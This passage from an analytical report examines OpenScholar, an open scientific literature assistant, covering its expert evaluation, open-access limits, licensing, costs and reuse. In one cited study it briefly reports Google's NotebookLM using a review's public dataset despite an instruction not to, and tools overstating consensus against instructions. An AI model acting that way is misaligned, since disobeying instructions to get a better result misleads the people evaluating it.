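| Human answers beside | Coverage | Relevance | Organisation | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 84% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 63% |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 3.5 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 58% |

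The share of human answers that judges rated useful is 26 points lower in the bottom row than in the top row, even though the human answers in all three comparisons came from the same set of 108.

Part of this could be a misreading of the preprint's table. The caption describes the figures in brackets as "relative" differences, which might mean percentages of the human score. The human answers would then have been useful 81%, 66% and 65% of the time. But that reading makes little sense for the other columns, where a coverage difference of 0.7% would be far too small to mention. It also still leaves a gap of 15 points or more.

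The judges may have scored the answers relative to each other. A 290-word answer can look complete next to GPT-4o's 281 words but thin next to OpenScholar-GPT-4o's 716. The scores fit this explanation fairly well, because coverage, which depends most on length, drops by 0.8 points, while relevance drops by only 0.3.

Another possible explanation is that the three comparisons used different judges or different selections from the 108 questions. The number of judges per pair varied, and the odd percentages suggest that some comparisons may not have included every question. A few strict judges could then have lowered the human scores in one comparison. Asai and colleagues don't report scores by judge or by question, so the preprint doesn't show which explanation is right.

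In either case, comparing scores from different rows is risky. The preprint describes GPT-4o as much less useful than the other systems, but its usefulness score is only 2.4 points below OpenScholar-8B's. The two differ more clearly when each is compared with the human answers rated beside it, where OpenScholar-8B is 8.7 points ahead and GPT-4o is 13.9 behind. The claim that OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers were useful 80% of the time calls for the same caution, since the figure might have been lower if they had been rated beside stronger answers.

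### Did length decide the result?

The most obvious rival explanation is that the judges simply preferred longer answers. OpenScholar-8B's answers were 2.0 times as long as the experts', and OpenScholar-GPT-4o's were 2.4 times as long. The gap may be even larger in the *Nature* article. Times Higher Education, reporting on that article, says OpenScholar's answers averaged 706 or 1,447 words, depending on the version, and the human ones 424. The human answers averaged 290 words in the preprint, so the team must have changed either the answers or the way it counted.

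The experts weren't told to write long answers, and their printed instructions neither set a target length nor mentioned that judges would score coverage. The judges were told to give the top coverage score only to answers that included important points beyond what was asked. An expert who answered only the question was therefore unlikely to get full marks for coverage.

Other studies disagree on how much an answer's length sways people. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from a public website where users compare answers from AI systems that can search the web. Users tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with preference as supporting ones. If OpenScholar's judges were like these users, OpenScholar-8B would have benefited from giving 21.6 citations per answer, compared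 with the experts' 6.0, whether or not the citations were relevant.

But researchers may judge differently from the general public. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied 12,249 comparisons of cited answers to scientific questions, all judged by researchers. They estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant:

| Feature of an answer | Change in its chance of winning |
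|---|---|
| More content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 points |
| Citations spread over more sources | +1.8 points |
| Greater length | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| More citations in total | −3.5 points |

Each figure is for an increase of one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between two answers. These results suggest that OpenScholar's answers won because they contained more information, not because they were longer. The study's judges resemble OpenScholar's more closely than Search Arena's do, but all the study's answers came from AI systems that had received the same papers. It may have been unusual in the study for one answer to be more than twice as long as the other.

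GPT-4o's own answers were well organised and about as long as the experts' answers, but lost to them, so good writing alone was evidently not enough to win. OpenScholar-GPT-4o had access to papers and also wrote 2.5 times as much as GPT-4o alone, so comparing the two systems can't separate the effect of access from that of length.

### The test with shortened answers

Asai and colleagues tested the effect of length. They picked 50 of the questions at random and had GPT-4o summarise OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers in under 300 words. The summaries averaged 333 words, which was over the limit and about 15% longer than the human answers. Judges then compared the summaries with the human answers as before.

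The evaluators preferred the shortened answer or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 76.8% for the full answers, so cutting more than half of the text made almost no difference. The margin of error is about 12 points, but even if the true figure were that much lower, the experts' answers would have won only 37% of the time. This is good evidence that length was not the main reason OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers did well against the experts'.

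The 75% figure is weaker evidence that the shortened answers were better than the human ones, because the preprint doesn't separate wins from ties. If 7% were ties, as with the full answers, the shortened ones won 68% of the time, but if 25% were ties, they won only half. Ties may well have become more common once the shortened answers were about as long as the human ones.

A summary also differs from an answer that was short from the start, because GPT-4o could choose the best points from 716 words and edited the text again. The result shows that OpenScholar-GPT-4o had found enough good material for a strong short answer, but not how well the experts would have done if they had written 700 words.

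The more important gap is that the team didn't shorten OpenScholar-8B's answers. The claim that a fully open system matches experts depends on that version, which beat the experts by a much smaller margin. Coverage was its only advantage, since it lost to the experts on organisation and relevance, and a strict word limit would probably have reduced its coverage. If shortening had turned 7% of the comparisons from wins into losses, the experts would have tied with it.

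The shortened answers scored 4.6 for coverage, higher than the full answers' 4.38. A summary can't cover more than the text it summarises, so the higher score must come from the choice of questions, the judges, or the contrast with the other answer. This is another reason to trust the judges' choices between two answers more than their scores.

Some judges remarked that both the shortened answer and the human one needed more detail. A longer answer can be better for a researcher if the extra text is correct and relevant, so length is partly a real advantage of OpenScholar, which can write 700 words in a minute and a half.

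### The judges' reasons

To find out what drove the choices, the team read 59 of the judges' explanations and noted which qualities they mentioned.

| Quality | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Coverage | 29% |
| Relevance | 23% |
| Organisation | 12% |
| Citations | 9% |

The list has no category for whether an answer was true. Explanations were optional, so these 59 may not be typical. At least a quarter of them mentioned none of the four qualities.

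The preprint includes five pairs of answers with the judge's scores and reasons. OpenScholar won four, but some of the reasons are less reassuring than the result.

One question was whether microcapsules can cross the blood-brain barrier. The judge preferred OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answer because it listed several kinds that supposedly could, and gave it full marks for coverage and relevance. That answer included the implausible claim that capsules 100 to 200 micrometres wide can cross the barrier. The human answer reported that particles of 10 to 100 nanometres work best. The smallest of OpenScholar's capsules would be a thousand times as wide as the largest of these particles. The judge saw both answers side by side but didn't mention the conflict.

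In a second case, someone asked for papers on generating synthetic data, especially hard reasoning problems. The judge chose OpenScholar-8B's answer and complained that the human one "only talked about 2-3 papers", although it cites six. The judge may have counted only those on mathematical problems. OpenScholar-8B's answer lists the same paper twice, as items three and five. The answer still got 5 out of 5 for organisation, a score that the instructions reserve for text without unnecessary repetition.

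A third question was about the latest work on adapting a certain type of language model for search. The judge acknowledged that the human answer covered more recent work, but slightly preferred OpenScholar-8B's because it was more comprehensive and the question seemed to come from "a novice", though a researcher with at least three years' experience had written it. OpenScholar-8B's answer got full marks on all three qualities, but it contains the inconsistent error figures.

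This last case points to a drawback of the rule that nobody could judge answers to their own questions. The rule stopped people from favouring their own work, but it also excluded the person who knew what the question was for. When Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 comparisons from their website, the experts chose the same answer as the original user only 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

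The judges sometimes noticed problems with sources. A physicist preferred OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answer on cooling tiny levitated particles, but noted that it cited theoretical papers for experimental techniques. The one printed case that the human won was about recent experiments on the Casimir force, a quantum effect that pushes or pulls on surfaces very close together. The judge found the experiments in OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answer too old. Many of its citations were from 2006 to 2012, while the human answer described studies from 2017, 2019 and 2021.

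Five examples can't show how often judges overlooked errors, but the team acknowledges that judges may have concentrated on the overall quality of the writing "instead of carefully evaluating factual correctness or citation accuracy". They could probably have checked the sources, because the documentation for the judging software, copied on Ecosyste.ms, shows that its data included a link and the relevant text for each citation.

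The experts had little time for each comparison. Reading one of OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers and the human answer takes just over four minutes at 240 words a minute. An expert who spent the average five minutes therefore had less than a minute left to give eight scores, choose a winner and check any of the roughly 16 citations. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts took 45 to 50 minutes to compare three reports.

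### What "matching experts" means

The human answers in the study averaged 290 words and six citations, about the size of a long paragraph in a published review. Writing a full review also involves deciding what it should cover, judging which studies are reliable, and building an argument over many pages, and nobody compared OpenScholar with people on those tasks. Times Higher Education went further than this evidence when it wrote that OpenScholar can outperform doctoral students and postdocs "in undertaking scientific literature reviews".

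The experts were early-career researchers who had chosen questions they didn't know the answers to. They spent about an hour finding papers and writing up their findings. An experienced specialist writing about their own subject would be harder to beat, and so would the same doctoral student given a week. The experts also worked without AI tools, which made for a clean comparison in 2024 but is increasingly unlike how researchers work.

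Asai and colleagues tried to match the judges to the topics, but note that judges may have missed finer differences outside their own specialities. Hwang and colleagues found some evidence that this matters. Experts agreed less with an automatic judge when the reports answered questions from their own research than when the topic was only close to their field. Specialists may look for things that neither a language model nor a researcher in a neighbouring field would.

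The preprint reports "superiority over human experts in five domains" but gives only overall results, so the study does not show that OpenScholar matches experts in every domain. With 108 questions spread across the five, results for any single domain would be very uncertain.

Researchers compared pairs of short answers, spending about five minutes on each pair. They found OpenScholar-8B's answers about as good as those a colleague had spent an hour on, and usually preferred OpenScholar-GPT-4o's to the human ones. The two systems took 0.9 and 1.5 minutes per answer, respectively. This saves a lot of time for someone who needs a first overview of an unfamiliar topic, even if they also open the cited papers. The team didn't test how much time researchers still save after checking an answer, or whether an expert working with OpenScholar writes a better answer than either does alone.

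## What the restriction to open-access papers leaves out

OpenScholar can miss a relevant paper because the paper is behind a paywall, it is newer than the datastore, the datastore has little from its field, or the search doesn't select it. Only the paywall is a direct result of the open-access rule. In each case the reader gets an answer that leaves out the paper, and the preprint describes no warning about what might be missing.

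| Gap | Why the paper is missing | What live search can add |
|---|---|---|
| Paywalled papers | Ai2 doesn't store their full text | The abstract |
| Recent papers | They appeared after the datastore's last date | The full text if it is open access, otherwise the abstract |
| Thinly covered fields | The datastore has few of their papers | Some abstracts, and a few open-access texts |
| Papers not selected | Other passages rank higher | A second chance of finding them |

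Live search helps most with recent papers. The newest version of the datastore described in the preprint ends in October 2024, so it has none of the 4.2 million articles, reviews and conference papers published in 2025. STM, a trade association of academic publishers, reports that count in its *OA Dashboard*.

For fields with little coverage, Semantic Scholar can add abstracts from a much larger collection, but only those of the most cited papers. The academic sites that Asai and colleagues name for the web search, arXiv and PubMed, are strong in physics, mathematics, computer science and biomedicine, but would be less useful to a sociologist or a civil engineer.

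Nobody has published a count of the datastore's papers by field. The documentation by Soldaini and Lo lists sociology, political science, history and art among its subjects, but without numbers. Their filters probably affect some fields more than others. For example, a full text must come with an abstract, which many humanities articles don't have. When the public demo opened in November 2024, it searched only open-access computer science papers, of which it had just over a million, according to Price (2024) in *Research Tools (Prototype)*.

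### What an abstract can't answer

OpenScholar has at most the abstract of a paywalled paper. Its datastore of "45 million open-access papers" probably includes some of these abstracts. Soldaini and Lo describe the whole collection as open access, but the entries without full text come from Semantic Scholar's general records, and the filters listed for them cover language, length and date, but not access.

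An abstract gives the main finding in about 190 words. Suppose that a paywalled study in the invented bird example reports in its abstract that green lights on offshore platforms attracted fewer migrating birds than white ones. Someone reviewing the topic might also want to know:

- **How the researchers counted the birds.** Radar and a search for dead birds in the morning measure different things, and the abstract may not mention which one they used.
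- **What made no difference.** The researchers may also have tested whether green lights reduced collisions, and found no effect. Authors have limited space in an abstract and often use it for their positive results.
- **Whether the effect was the same for young birds.** Figures for subgroups are usually in the results section or a table, and the datastore has no tables even from free papers.

Missing null results are the most harmful omission. If the model doesn't have the methods, its answer will be vague about them, which a reader can notice. But an answer based only on the positive findings from a dozen abstracts can make the evidence look more consistent than it is, even though every citation supports its sentence.

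### How much of the literature is open access

Rogue Scholar's *Snapshot 2024* (2025) gives shares by field for articles, reviews, books and book chapters published in 2024. The figures come from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. The last column, calculated from the same data, leaves out "bronze" publications, which publishers make free to read without a clear open licence. Publishers can often withdraw free access to such articles, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Science and Engineering Indicators*.

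| Field | Publications | Open access | Open access without bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 815,000 | 52% | 47% |
| Health sciences | 1,594,000 | 49% | 44% |
| Social sciences | 2,053,000 | 41% | 34% |
| Physical sciences | 2,568,000 | 38% | 33% |

Other counts differ, mostly because they define open access differently or include other kinds of publication. STM puts the 2025 share at about 50% across all fields, excluding books. STM's *Open Access Uptake by Discipline* also finds that the social sciences and humanities have caught up with science, technology and medicine in open-access share, so books may partly explain the lower share for social sciences in the table. In *Open access insights on disciplinary and global growth*, the publisher Elsevier reports lower shares for 2023 of 43% in medicine and 39% in life sciences, both up six points since 2020.

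Suppose a review should cover 100 papers from 2024. In the life sciences, about 52 of them would be open access, and OpenScholar would have at most an abstract for the other 48. In the physical sciences, about 38 would be open access, leaving 62 with at most an abstract.

The difference matters more for questions that need details from several particular papers. If someone wants to compare the methods of three studies, the chance that all three are open access is 0.52³, or 14%, in the life sciences and 0.38³, or 5%, in the physical sciences. (This treats the three papers as independent, which they may not be if they come from the same journal or research group.)

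Most reviews also cite older work, and less of that is free. The US National Science Foundation's *The importance of providing open science* reports that 51% of articles from 2022 were open access, compared with 23% from 2003. If a review drew equally on those two years, a system restricted to open-access papers would have the full text of at most 37% of its sources.

These percentages are upper limits, because Ai2 still has to find a free copy of each paper and extract clean text from it. Only 21% of the entries have full text in the version of the datastore used for the preprint's tests. Ai2's newer Scholar QA system updates its indexes continually, which largely solves the problem of recent papers, but its share of full texts is no higher. Singh and colleagues report 11.7 million full texts and more than 100 million abstracts.

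### A test with and without library access

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much access matters for AI tools that search the literature. The study used a published review, led by Schultz, of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The review covers 102 articles from 1968 to 2023 that contain the exact phrase, of which 18 discuss the plume in substance and 84 mention it in passing.

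The researchers scored five of the study's six general-purpose AI tools on finding these articles. They excluded the search by the sixth, Google's NotebookLM, because it had used the review's public dataset despite an instruction not to. They then tested two of the five, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, with and without a login to the University of Manchester's library. Both are coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can use a browser logged in to the library.

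| Tool | Articles found | Found after library login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | – |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | – |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |
| Claude's web interface | 7 | – |

Without the library login, the five tools together found 57 of the 102 articles. (Gemini reported finding 35 but named only 16, so the true total may be higher.) Together they found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Most of the gain from logging in came from journals on the publisher Wiley's platform, where Codex found 53 of 62 articles with the login and 21 without it, and Claude Code found 53 with it and 12 without.

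Paywalls were one of several obstacles. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code, which found none of the 11 in the set before the login. Codex could access the site and found eight. Wiley has the older articles from the journal *Weather* only as scanned images, so a search can't match words inside them. Search results also depended heavily on how much of each paper was indexed. For "Spanish plume", Web of Science, which searches titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results, while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183.

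The study has several limits, most of which Al Kalbani and colleagues point out. They tested one topic and ran each tool once per task. The library login also got the agents past some websites' blocks on automated visitors, so subscriptions don't explain all of the gain. And full-text access helps more with finding every article that contains a phrase than with most research questions, because a passing mention rarely appears in an abstract. Someone who wanted only the main work on the plume would need just the 18 substantial articles, and the tools found between 4 and 12 of those in the initial searches.

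AI tools also made errors when they had the full text. The researchers gave Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM all 102 articles and asked them to classify each one. All three recognised the 18 substantial articles, but they also classed 40 to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. Two experts found the tools' literature syntheses largely accurate but not very insightful. All three overstated how far the literature agrees, despite instructions not to claim a consensus without evidence. One repeated a mistaken description of the plume that appears in several articles. The researchers think their prompt partly caused the lack of insight, since it penalised unsupported statements and didn't ask for interpretation.

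Al Kalbani and colleagues cite OpenScholar as an example of the specialised tools they did not test, and its score would be hard to predict. It searches a datastore that Ai2 has already collected, so websites can't block the search, which might have helped with the free meteorological articles. But OpenScholar can't use a library login, and 62 of the 102 articles are on Wiley's platform. It also starts its answer from ten passages, which come from ten papers at most, and even with its later searches it wouldn't produce a list of 102. That is fine for answering a question, but a systematic review is supposed to find every relevant paper.

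### Papers it could have cited but didn't

Some experts complained that OpenScholar sometimes cited outdated or unrepresentative papers, but this complaint was not very common. Only 9% of the explanations the team analysed mentioned citations at all, a category that included whether an answer cited the key papers in its field. However, a judge from a neighbouring speciality may not know the key papers, and so may not notice when they are missing.

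The answer on cooling levitated particles illustrates the problem. It describes feedback cooling, in which researchers measure a particle's position and apply a force against its motion. But one of the sources it cites for this is a theoretical paper on cavity cooling, a different technique that uses light scattered between mirrors.

Asai gives another example in the launch post. Robot planning software has to check whether the robot can move from one position to the next without hitting anything, a step called edge evaluation. The demo's answer on this subject left out the paper that first identified edge evaluation as the main bottleneck in planning.

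Paywalls probably don't explain many of these cases, because physicists and computer scientists post much of their work on arXiv, where anyone can read it. The demo overlooked RT-2, a robotics model with 55 billion parameters, even though the paper on it was free to read and more than a year old. Adding paywalled papers to the datastore would not have helped the demo find that paper, and might have made that slightly harder by giving the search more passages to choose from.

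Scholar QA addresses this more directly. If a passage it has found cites another paper, the system can also give the language model the cited paper's abstract. Singh and colleagues say this lets the model cite foundational sources that the search missed. It should help in cases where OpenScholar credits a method to a later paper, as long as that paper cites the original.

### Fields without any test

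ScholarQABench has no questions from the social sciences or from engineering outside computing. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold in other fields, particularly those where access to papers is more restricted.

The choice of fields in the expert study probably favored OpenScholar, because the questions came from areas such as machine learning, astrophysics, photonics and genetics, where much of the literature is free. The people who wrote the human answers worked at research institutions and could presumably read subscription journals as well. OpenScholar did well against them without that access, but its disadvantage would be greater in a field where most of the important papers are paywalled.

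Nobody has measured how much more the restriction affects OpenScholar's answers in fields where fewer papers are free. A useful test would take questions from fields such as sociology or civil engineering and have annotators with full library access write the grading rubrics. If the annotators also relied on free papers, their rubrics would have the same gaps as OpenScholar's answers, and the missing papers wouldn't affect the scores.

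### Copyright and licensed text

OpenScholar leaves out paywalled papers to respect licences and copyright. This decision evidently took some work, because the preprint credits six of its authors with "legal discussions on paper licensing". Asai and colleagues note that people are still discussing what fair use of data means for systems like theirs, and they leave the inclusion of copyrighted papers to future work. They do not argue that using paywalled text would be illegal.

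A retrieval system stores a copy of a paper's text, passes parts of it to a language model, and may show excerpts to the reader. A library subscription normally covers only reading by the library's members. OpenScholar's team also lets anyone download the datastore, so including paywalled papers would mean giving away the publishers' articles.

PaperQA2's developers made the opposite choice. They had access to licensed papers, but other researchers can't search their collection as they can OpenScholar's.

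Asai suggests in the launch post that a future system might include paywalled papers "responsibly", for example by restricting verbatim copying and linking to the publisher's site. The system would still have to store and process the full text, so Ai2 would need the publishers' permission or a legal exception. Citations would also be harder to check, because a reader without a subscription couldn't open the cited paper.

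### Ways to reach paywalled papers

Several newer tools rely on access that the user or the vendor already has. According to Anthropic's *Literature access*, a documentation page for its Claude models, Claude first looks for an open-access copy. If there is none, it tries any publisher for which the user has supplied a key (Elsevier and Springer Nature are the two listed), then the user's library, and finally the publisher's own page. The keys don't bypass paywalls, so the user still needs a subscription.

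A vendor can also supply the papers itself. In *AI research assistants vs. journal access* (2026), DeepDyve advertises its own assistant, which it says reads the full text of papers in the company's paywalled collection, including methods and supplements, as well as open-access papers and files that users upload. The assistant can't read other paywalled papers unless the user uploads them.

Researchers can also connect a language model to papers they have already collected. Tay's *The agentic researcher* describes models that search university repositories and a person's library in Zotero, a program for storing papers and references. This works well for someone who has spent years in a field, but less well for a newcomer, who has few papers saved and is most likely to want an overview.

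None of these arrangements adds a paper to OpenScholar's datastore. They also make answers harder to reproduce, because two people with different subscriptions can ask the same question and get answers based on different papers. OpenScholar's code is open, so a university could in principle index the journals it subscribes to and search them the same way, if its contracts with publishers allow that.

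The gap will also shrink as more authors publish open access, but slowly. According to STM, immediate open access, usually called gold, was an option for 84% of the articles published in 2025, but only about half of those were published that way. Growth in open access has slowed since 2021, and new open-access articles don't free the older ones that a review also needs.

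## What is open about it, what it costs and who has used it

Because the datastore leaves out paywalled text, the OpenScholar team could publish it, along with nearly everything else the team made. In the launch post, Asai wrote that, as far as the team knew, this was the first open release of a complete scientific assistant, including the data, the training recipe and the finished model.

### What the team released

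| Part | What an outsider can do with it | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Run and change the whole process, or retrain the model | Apache 2.0 |
| OpenScholar-8B's weights (its parameters) | Run the model on their own computer | Apache 2.0 at first, since changed |
| Retriever | Encode new papers and questions | Apache 2.0 |
| Reranker | Score passages from any search | "Free to use" |
| Training data | Train another model on the same 130,135 examples | "Free to use" |
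| peS2o, the papers' text | Copy it or build a different index | ODC-By |
| Datastore and index, versions 2 and 3 | Search the same passages without computing the vectors again | "Free to use" |
| ScholarQABench | Test another system on the same questions | "Free to use" |
| Expert judgements | Recount the wins and losses | "Free to use" |
| 50,000 questions from the demo | Study what people ask | CC BY 4.0 |

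Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep its notices. CC BY 4.0 and ODC-By require credit. Soldaini and Lo chose ODC-By for peS2o. That license covers the collection as a database, so each paper in it keeps its own copyright. In February 2026, Ai2 described the models, index and data as "free to use", but anyone who wants to republish them would need to check the exact terms.

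The expert judgements may be the most underused part of the release. Asai and colleagues don't explain in the preprint how many comparisons the 51% is based on, or why the same human answers got such different scores when judged alongside different systems. But they published the results with the software the judges used, so someone could try to answer both questions without recruiting new experts.

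### Whose licence applies to the model

Ai2 first listed OpenScholar-8B under the wrong licence, Apache 2.0. In *License incompatibility*, qiuqiu666, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, pointed out that the model derives from Llama 3.1, which Meta doesn't let anyone pass on under looser terms. Unlike Apache 2.0, the licence in Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* (2024) requires a notice crediting Llama, binds users to a list of acceptable uses, and sets extra conditions for companies above a certain number of monthly users.

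Asai replied that Apache 2.0 had been chosen by accident during the upload, and changed the licence, presumably to Meta's. The user had also complained that the model's name didn't begin with "Llama 3", which they thought was required, but its full name, Llama-3.1_OpenScholar-8B, does. The licence change makes little difference to a university lab, but a company that built a product on the model while the page still listed Apache 2.0 should read Meta's terms.

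### Open weights, open source and reproducibility

People often use "open" to mean three different things. A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters and run it. Software is open source if its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. A result is reproducible if other people can repeat the work and get about the same answer.

OpenScholar's code is open source. OpenScholar-8B is built on Meta's Llama and is better described as an open-weight model, because Meta restricts how it can be used. Meta also hasn't published Llama's training text, so nobody outside the company can rebuild the model from scratch or check which papers Llama was trained on. The OpenScholar team's training data are public, and another group could use them to train a base model with fewer restrictions.

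Most of what someone needs to reproduce OpenScholar-8B's results is available: the weights, the questions, the older datastore used in the preprint's tests and the passages the team retrieved. The answers would still differ a little because the model's output is partly random. Scoring is a bigger obstacle, because an OpenAI model judges the answers to the 100 computer science questions. Even a test of the fully open version therefore depends on a closed model, whose scores vary from run to run.

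OpenScholar-GPT-4o is much harder to reproduce. Outsiders can inspect how it searches and what instructions it gives GPT-4o, but they can't download GPT-4o. Once OpenAI stops offering that model to developers, nobody will be able to generate new answers with the version of OpenScholar that experts clearly favoured.

Asai and colleagues write that OpenScholar-8B avoids relying on proprietary language models "or retrieval systems". The claim about retrieval systems is too strong, because the process they describe searches the web through You.com, a commercial service. Users need their own key for You.com and another for Semantic Scholar, which is free but runs on Ai2's servers. The code works without You.com, but it is unclear how much worse the answers get, because the team tested removing other parts one at a time but not the web search.

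### What a local copy needs

OpenScholar's language model has eight billion parameters, which take up about 16 GB at the usual two bytes each and fit on a single high-end graphics card. The retriever is 436 MB, according to its download page. The reranker is also small, at 0.6 billion parameters according to Hugging Face's *OpenSciLM* or 340 million according to the preprint.

The index is a different matter. Asai and colleagues warn in the code documentation that it needs "a lot of CPU memory" but don't give a figure. A rough one is possible. Contriever, the model that the retriever is based on, produces vectors of 768 numbers, and each number normally takes four bytes:

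234 million × 768 × 4 bytes ≈ 719 GB

Storing the numbers less precisely would cut the memory needed by half or more, with some loss of accuracy. That would still be far more memory than an ordinary desktop computer has, so a lab would need a large server. Retraining the 8B model also takes powerful hardware. The team used eight A100s, Nvidia chips for data centres.

A user can run the model locally without hosting the index, because Ai2 now offers a search of its full-text passages through Semantic Scholar. But the user then depends on Ai2's service and has to send it the search terms.

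### What a question costs

The preprint gives these costs per question for the computer science set, in US dollars:

| Model that writes the answer | Alone | With plain retrieval | With OpenScholar's process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (further trained in the last column) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.006 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

PaperQA2 cost between $0.30 and $2.30 per question, depending on how many PDFs it processed. A thousand questions would cost about $3 with OpenScholar-8B, $50 with OpenScholar-GPT-4o, and $300 to $2,300 with PaperQA2.

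The team ran the Llama models, including OpenScholar-8B, on its own machines and estimated the cost from the prices of Together.ai, a company that runs open models for customers. The estimates look rough. Plain retrieval adds about 2,500 words of passages to the model's input, and services like this normally charge for input, yet the estimated Llama costs are the same with and without retrieval. The estimates also seem to cover only the language model. If a server with enough memory for the index costs $5 an hour, it costs $120 a day, as much as 40,000 questions at $0.003 each. A private copy would therefore be cheap per question only for an institution that asks a great many questions.

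In the launch post, Asai calls OpenScholar-8B "100x more cost-efficient" than PaperQA2, which is correct for PaperQA2's cheapest runs. Much of that gap comes from using a small model instead of GPT-4o. When both systems use GPT-4o, OpenScholar is 6 to 46 times cheaper.

With GPT-4o, the steps OpenScholar adds to plain retrieval cost four cents per question and raise correctness by 5.3 points. Few researchers would mind paying that, but a company handling millions of questions might.

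The preprint's figure for Perplexity Pro, $0.002 per question, is hardly comparable with its figures for other systems. Asai and colleagues divided the $20 monthly subscription by 9,000, the most questions a subscriber could ask in a month. A subscriber who asks 100 questions a month pays $0.20 per question.

Times Higher Education, citing the *Nature* article, reports costs of 1 or 5 cents. The 5-cent figure matches the preprint's figure for OpenScholar-GPT-4o. The 1-cent figure matches the one for OpenScholar-70B but is about three times the one for OpenScholar-8B, so the team may have revised the 8B estimate or rounded it up.

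### Who has used the demo

Times Higher Education reported that more than 30,000 people had used the free demo by the time of the *Nature* article and had asked it nearly 90,000 questions. That is about three each, so many people probably tried it once or twice and didn't come back. In University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), Hajishirzi said the team got far more questions than it had expected and found that colleagues and other scientists were actively using the system. She took this as a sign of the need for open, transparent tools. The need may equally be for free tools, since people can use a website without caring whether its code is public.

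Ai2's *Literature Synthesis Queries* contains 50,000 questions from users, each labelled by subject and purpose. Among the first 100 that Ai2 displays, 36 are about computer science, 18 about medicine and 14 about engineering. About two-thirds are requests for an explanation or overview, and about a quarter are requests only for papers on a topic. These 100 may not be typical of the rest, but they don't look much like the questions in ScholarQABench. Engineering outside computing is well represented, for example, and the benchmark doesn't cover it. Many of the questions are only a few words long, such as "Dc arc fault detection method". Others are sentences from someone's draft, apparently pasted in to get a citation or better wording, and one is about how to make a healthy sandwich.

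Ai2 was still offering the demo in February 2026, under the name OpenSciLM. It has been dropping the name OpenScholar, at least on its own site. Ai2's announcement of the *Nature* article included "OpenScholar" when infoDOCKET quoted it on 4 February, but the same sentence on Ai2's page now has "the model" instead. The launch post, which still invites readers to try the demo, has changed in the same way. Neither post explains the change. The models on Hugging Face have also moved to the new name, and GitHub lists the demo's code as "openscilm", last updated on 4 February 2026. Readers looking for the system may need to search for both names.

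Far fewer people run OpenScholar themselves. Hugging Face shows 529 recent downloads of the 8B model and 135 of the retriever. Ai2 now focuses on Asta, a newer research assistant, and DR Tulu, a follow-up model.

### Medea, a system built on OpenScholar

The best-documented reuse is in drug discovery. Sui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Medea*, describe an AI agent from Harvard that analyses omics data, meaning large-scale measurements of things like gene activity in cells. In one of their tests, the agent gets a disease, a type of cell and five genes, and has to pick the gene that looks most promising as a target for a drug. For rheumatoid arthritis and a certain type of immune cell, it would go roughly like this:

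1. A planning module turns the request into steps and checks that the available data and tools suit that disease and cell type.
2. An analysis module writes and runs code, for example to query a model of how genes behave in different cells.
3. A literature module searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and discards irrelevant papers. OpenScholar then writes a summary of the rest.
4. Several language models compare the analysis, the literature summary and an answer from memory. They agree on a gene or decline to choose.

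Medea finds its papers through other services, so it appears to use OpenScholar for writing rather than for its datastore. A closed product with only a chat window would be awkward to use this way.

Across 2,400 of these tests, Medea was generally more accurate with all its modules than with only some of them. The literature module on its own declined to answer 77.6% of the time, which Sui and colleagues attribute to how little research there is on drug targets in specific cell types. GPT-4o, answering from memory, almost never declined, but it was wrong in 80% of the type 1 diabetes cases. Declining is better than sending a laboratory after the wrong gene. It is unknown how much OpenScholar contributed to these results, because Sui and colleagues removed the whole literature module rather than swapping OpenScholar for another summariser.

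### Is the openness worth the trouble?

Min-Yen Kan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, told *Science* that releasing open-source research of this kind is very important because others can replicate it. His research group, WING, quotes the remark in *Open-source AI for science*.

OpenScholar's openness has let outsiders test its claims. The rerun that cast doubt on its lead in correctness used the public questions and rubrics, and the team at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory got its higher citation scores by searching the released datastore. Outsiders could hardly run such checks on a commercial product whose papers and tests are secret. They can also read OpenScholar's code to learn details such as how the citation bonus works, which users of a closed system would have to guess.

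Privacy is another reason to run OpenScholar locally. One of the published demo questions describes a new way to shorten a medical scan and asks for help with the introduction to an article about it. The dataset has no column for names, but a researcher may not want an unpublished idea in a public dataset or on a company's servers. Running OpenScholar-8B locally avoids this only if the live searches are turned off, because they send the question to You.com and keywords to Semantic Scholar. If GPT-4o writes the answer, the question and the passages also go to OpenAI.

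A commercial tool is easier for most people who just want an answer, because it needs no server or API keys and the company keeps its model and index up to date. OpenScholar's released datastore ends in October 2024, so someone has to add newer papers and compute their vectors. But a company can change or withdraw its product, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Researchers who must document their exact search in a published review can keep a copy of OpenScholar's model and datastore and rerun the same search years later.

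## How OpenScholar compares with AI systems that search

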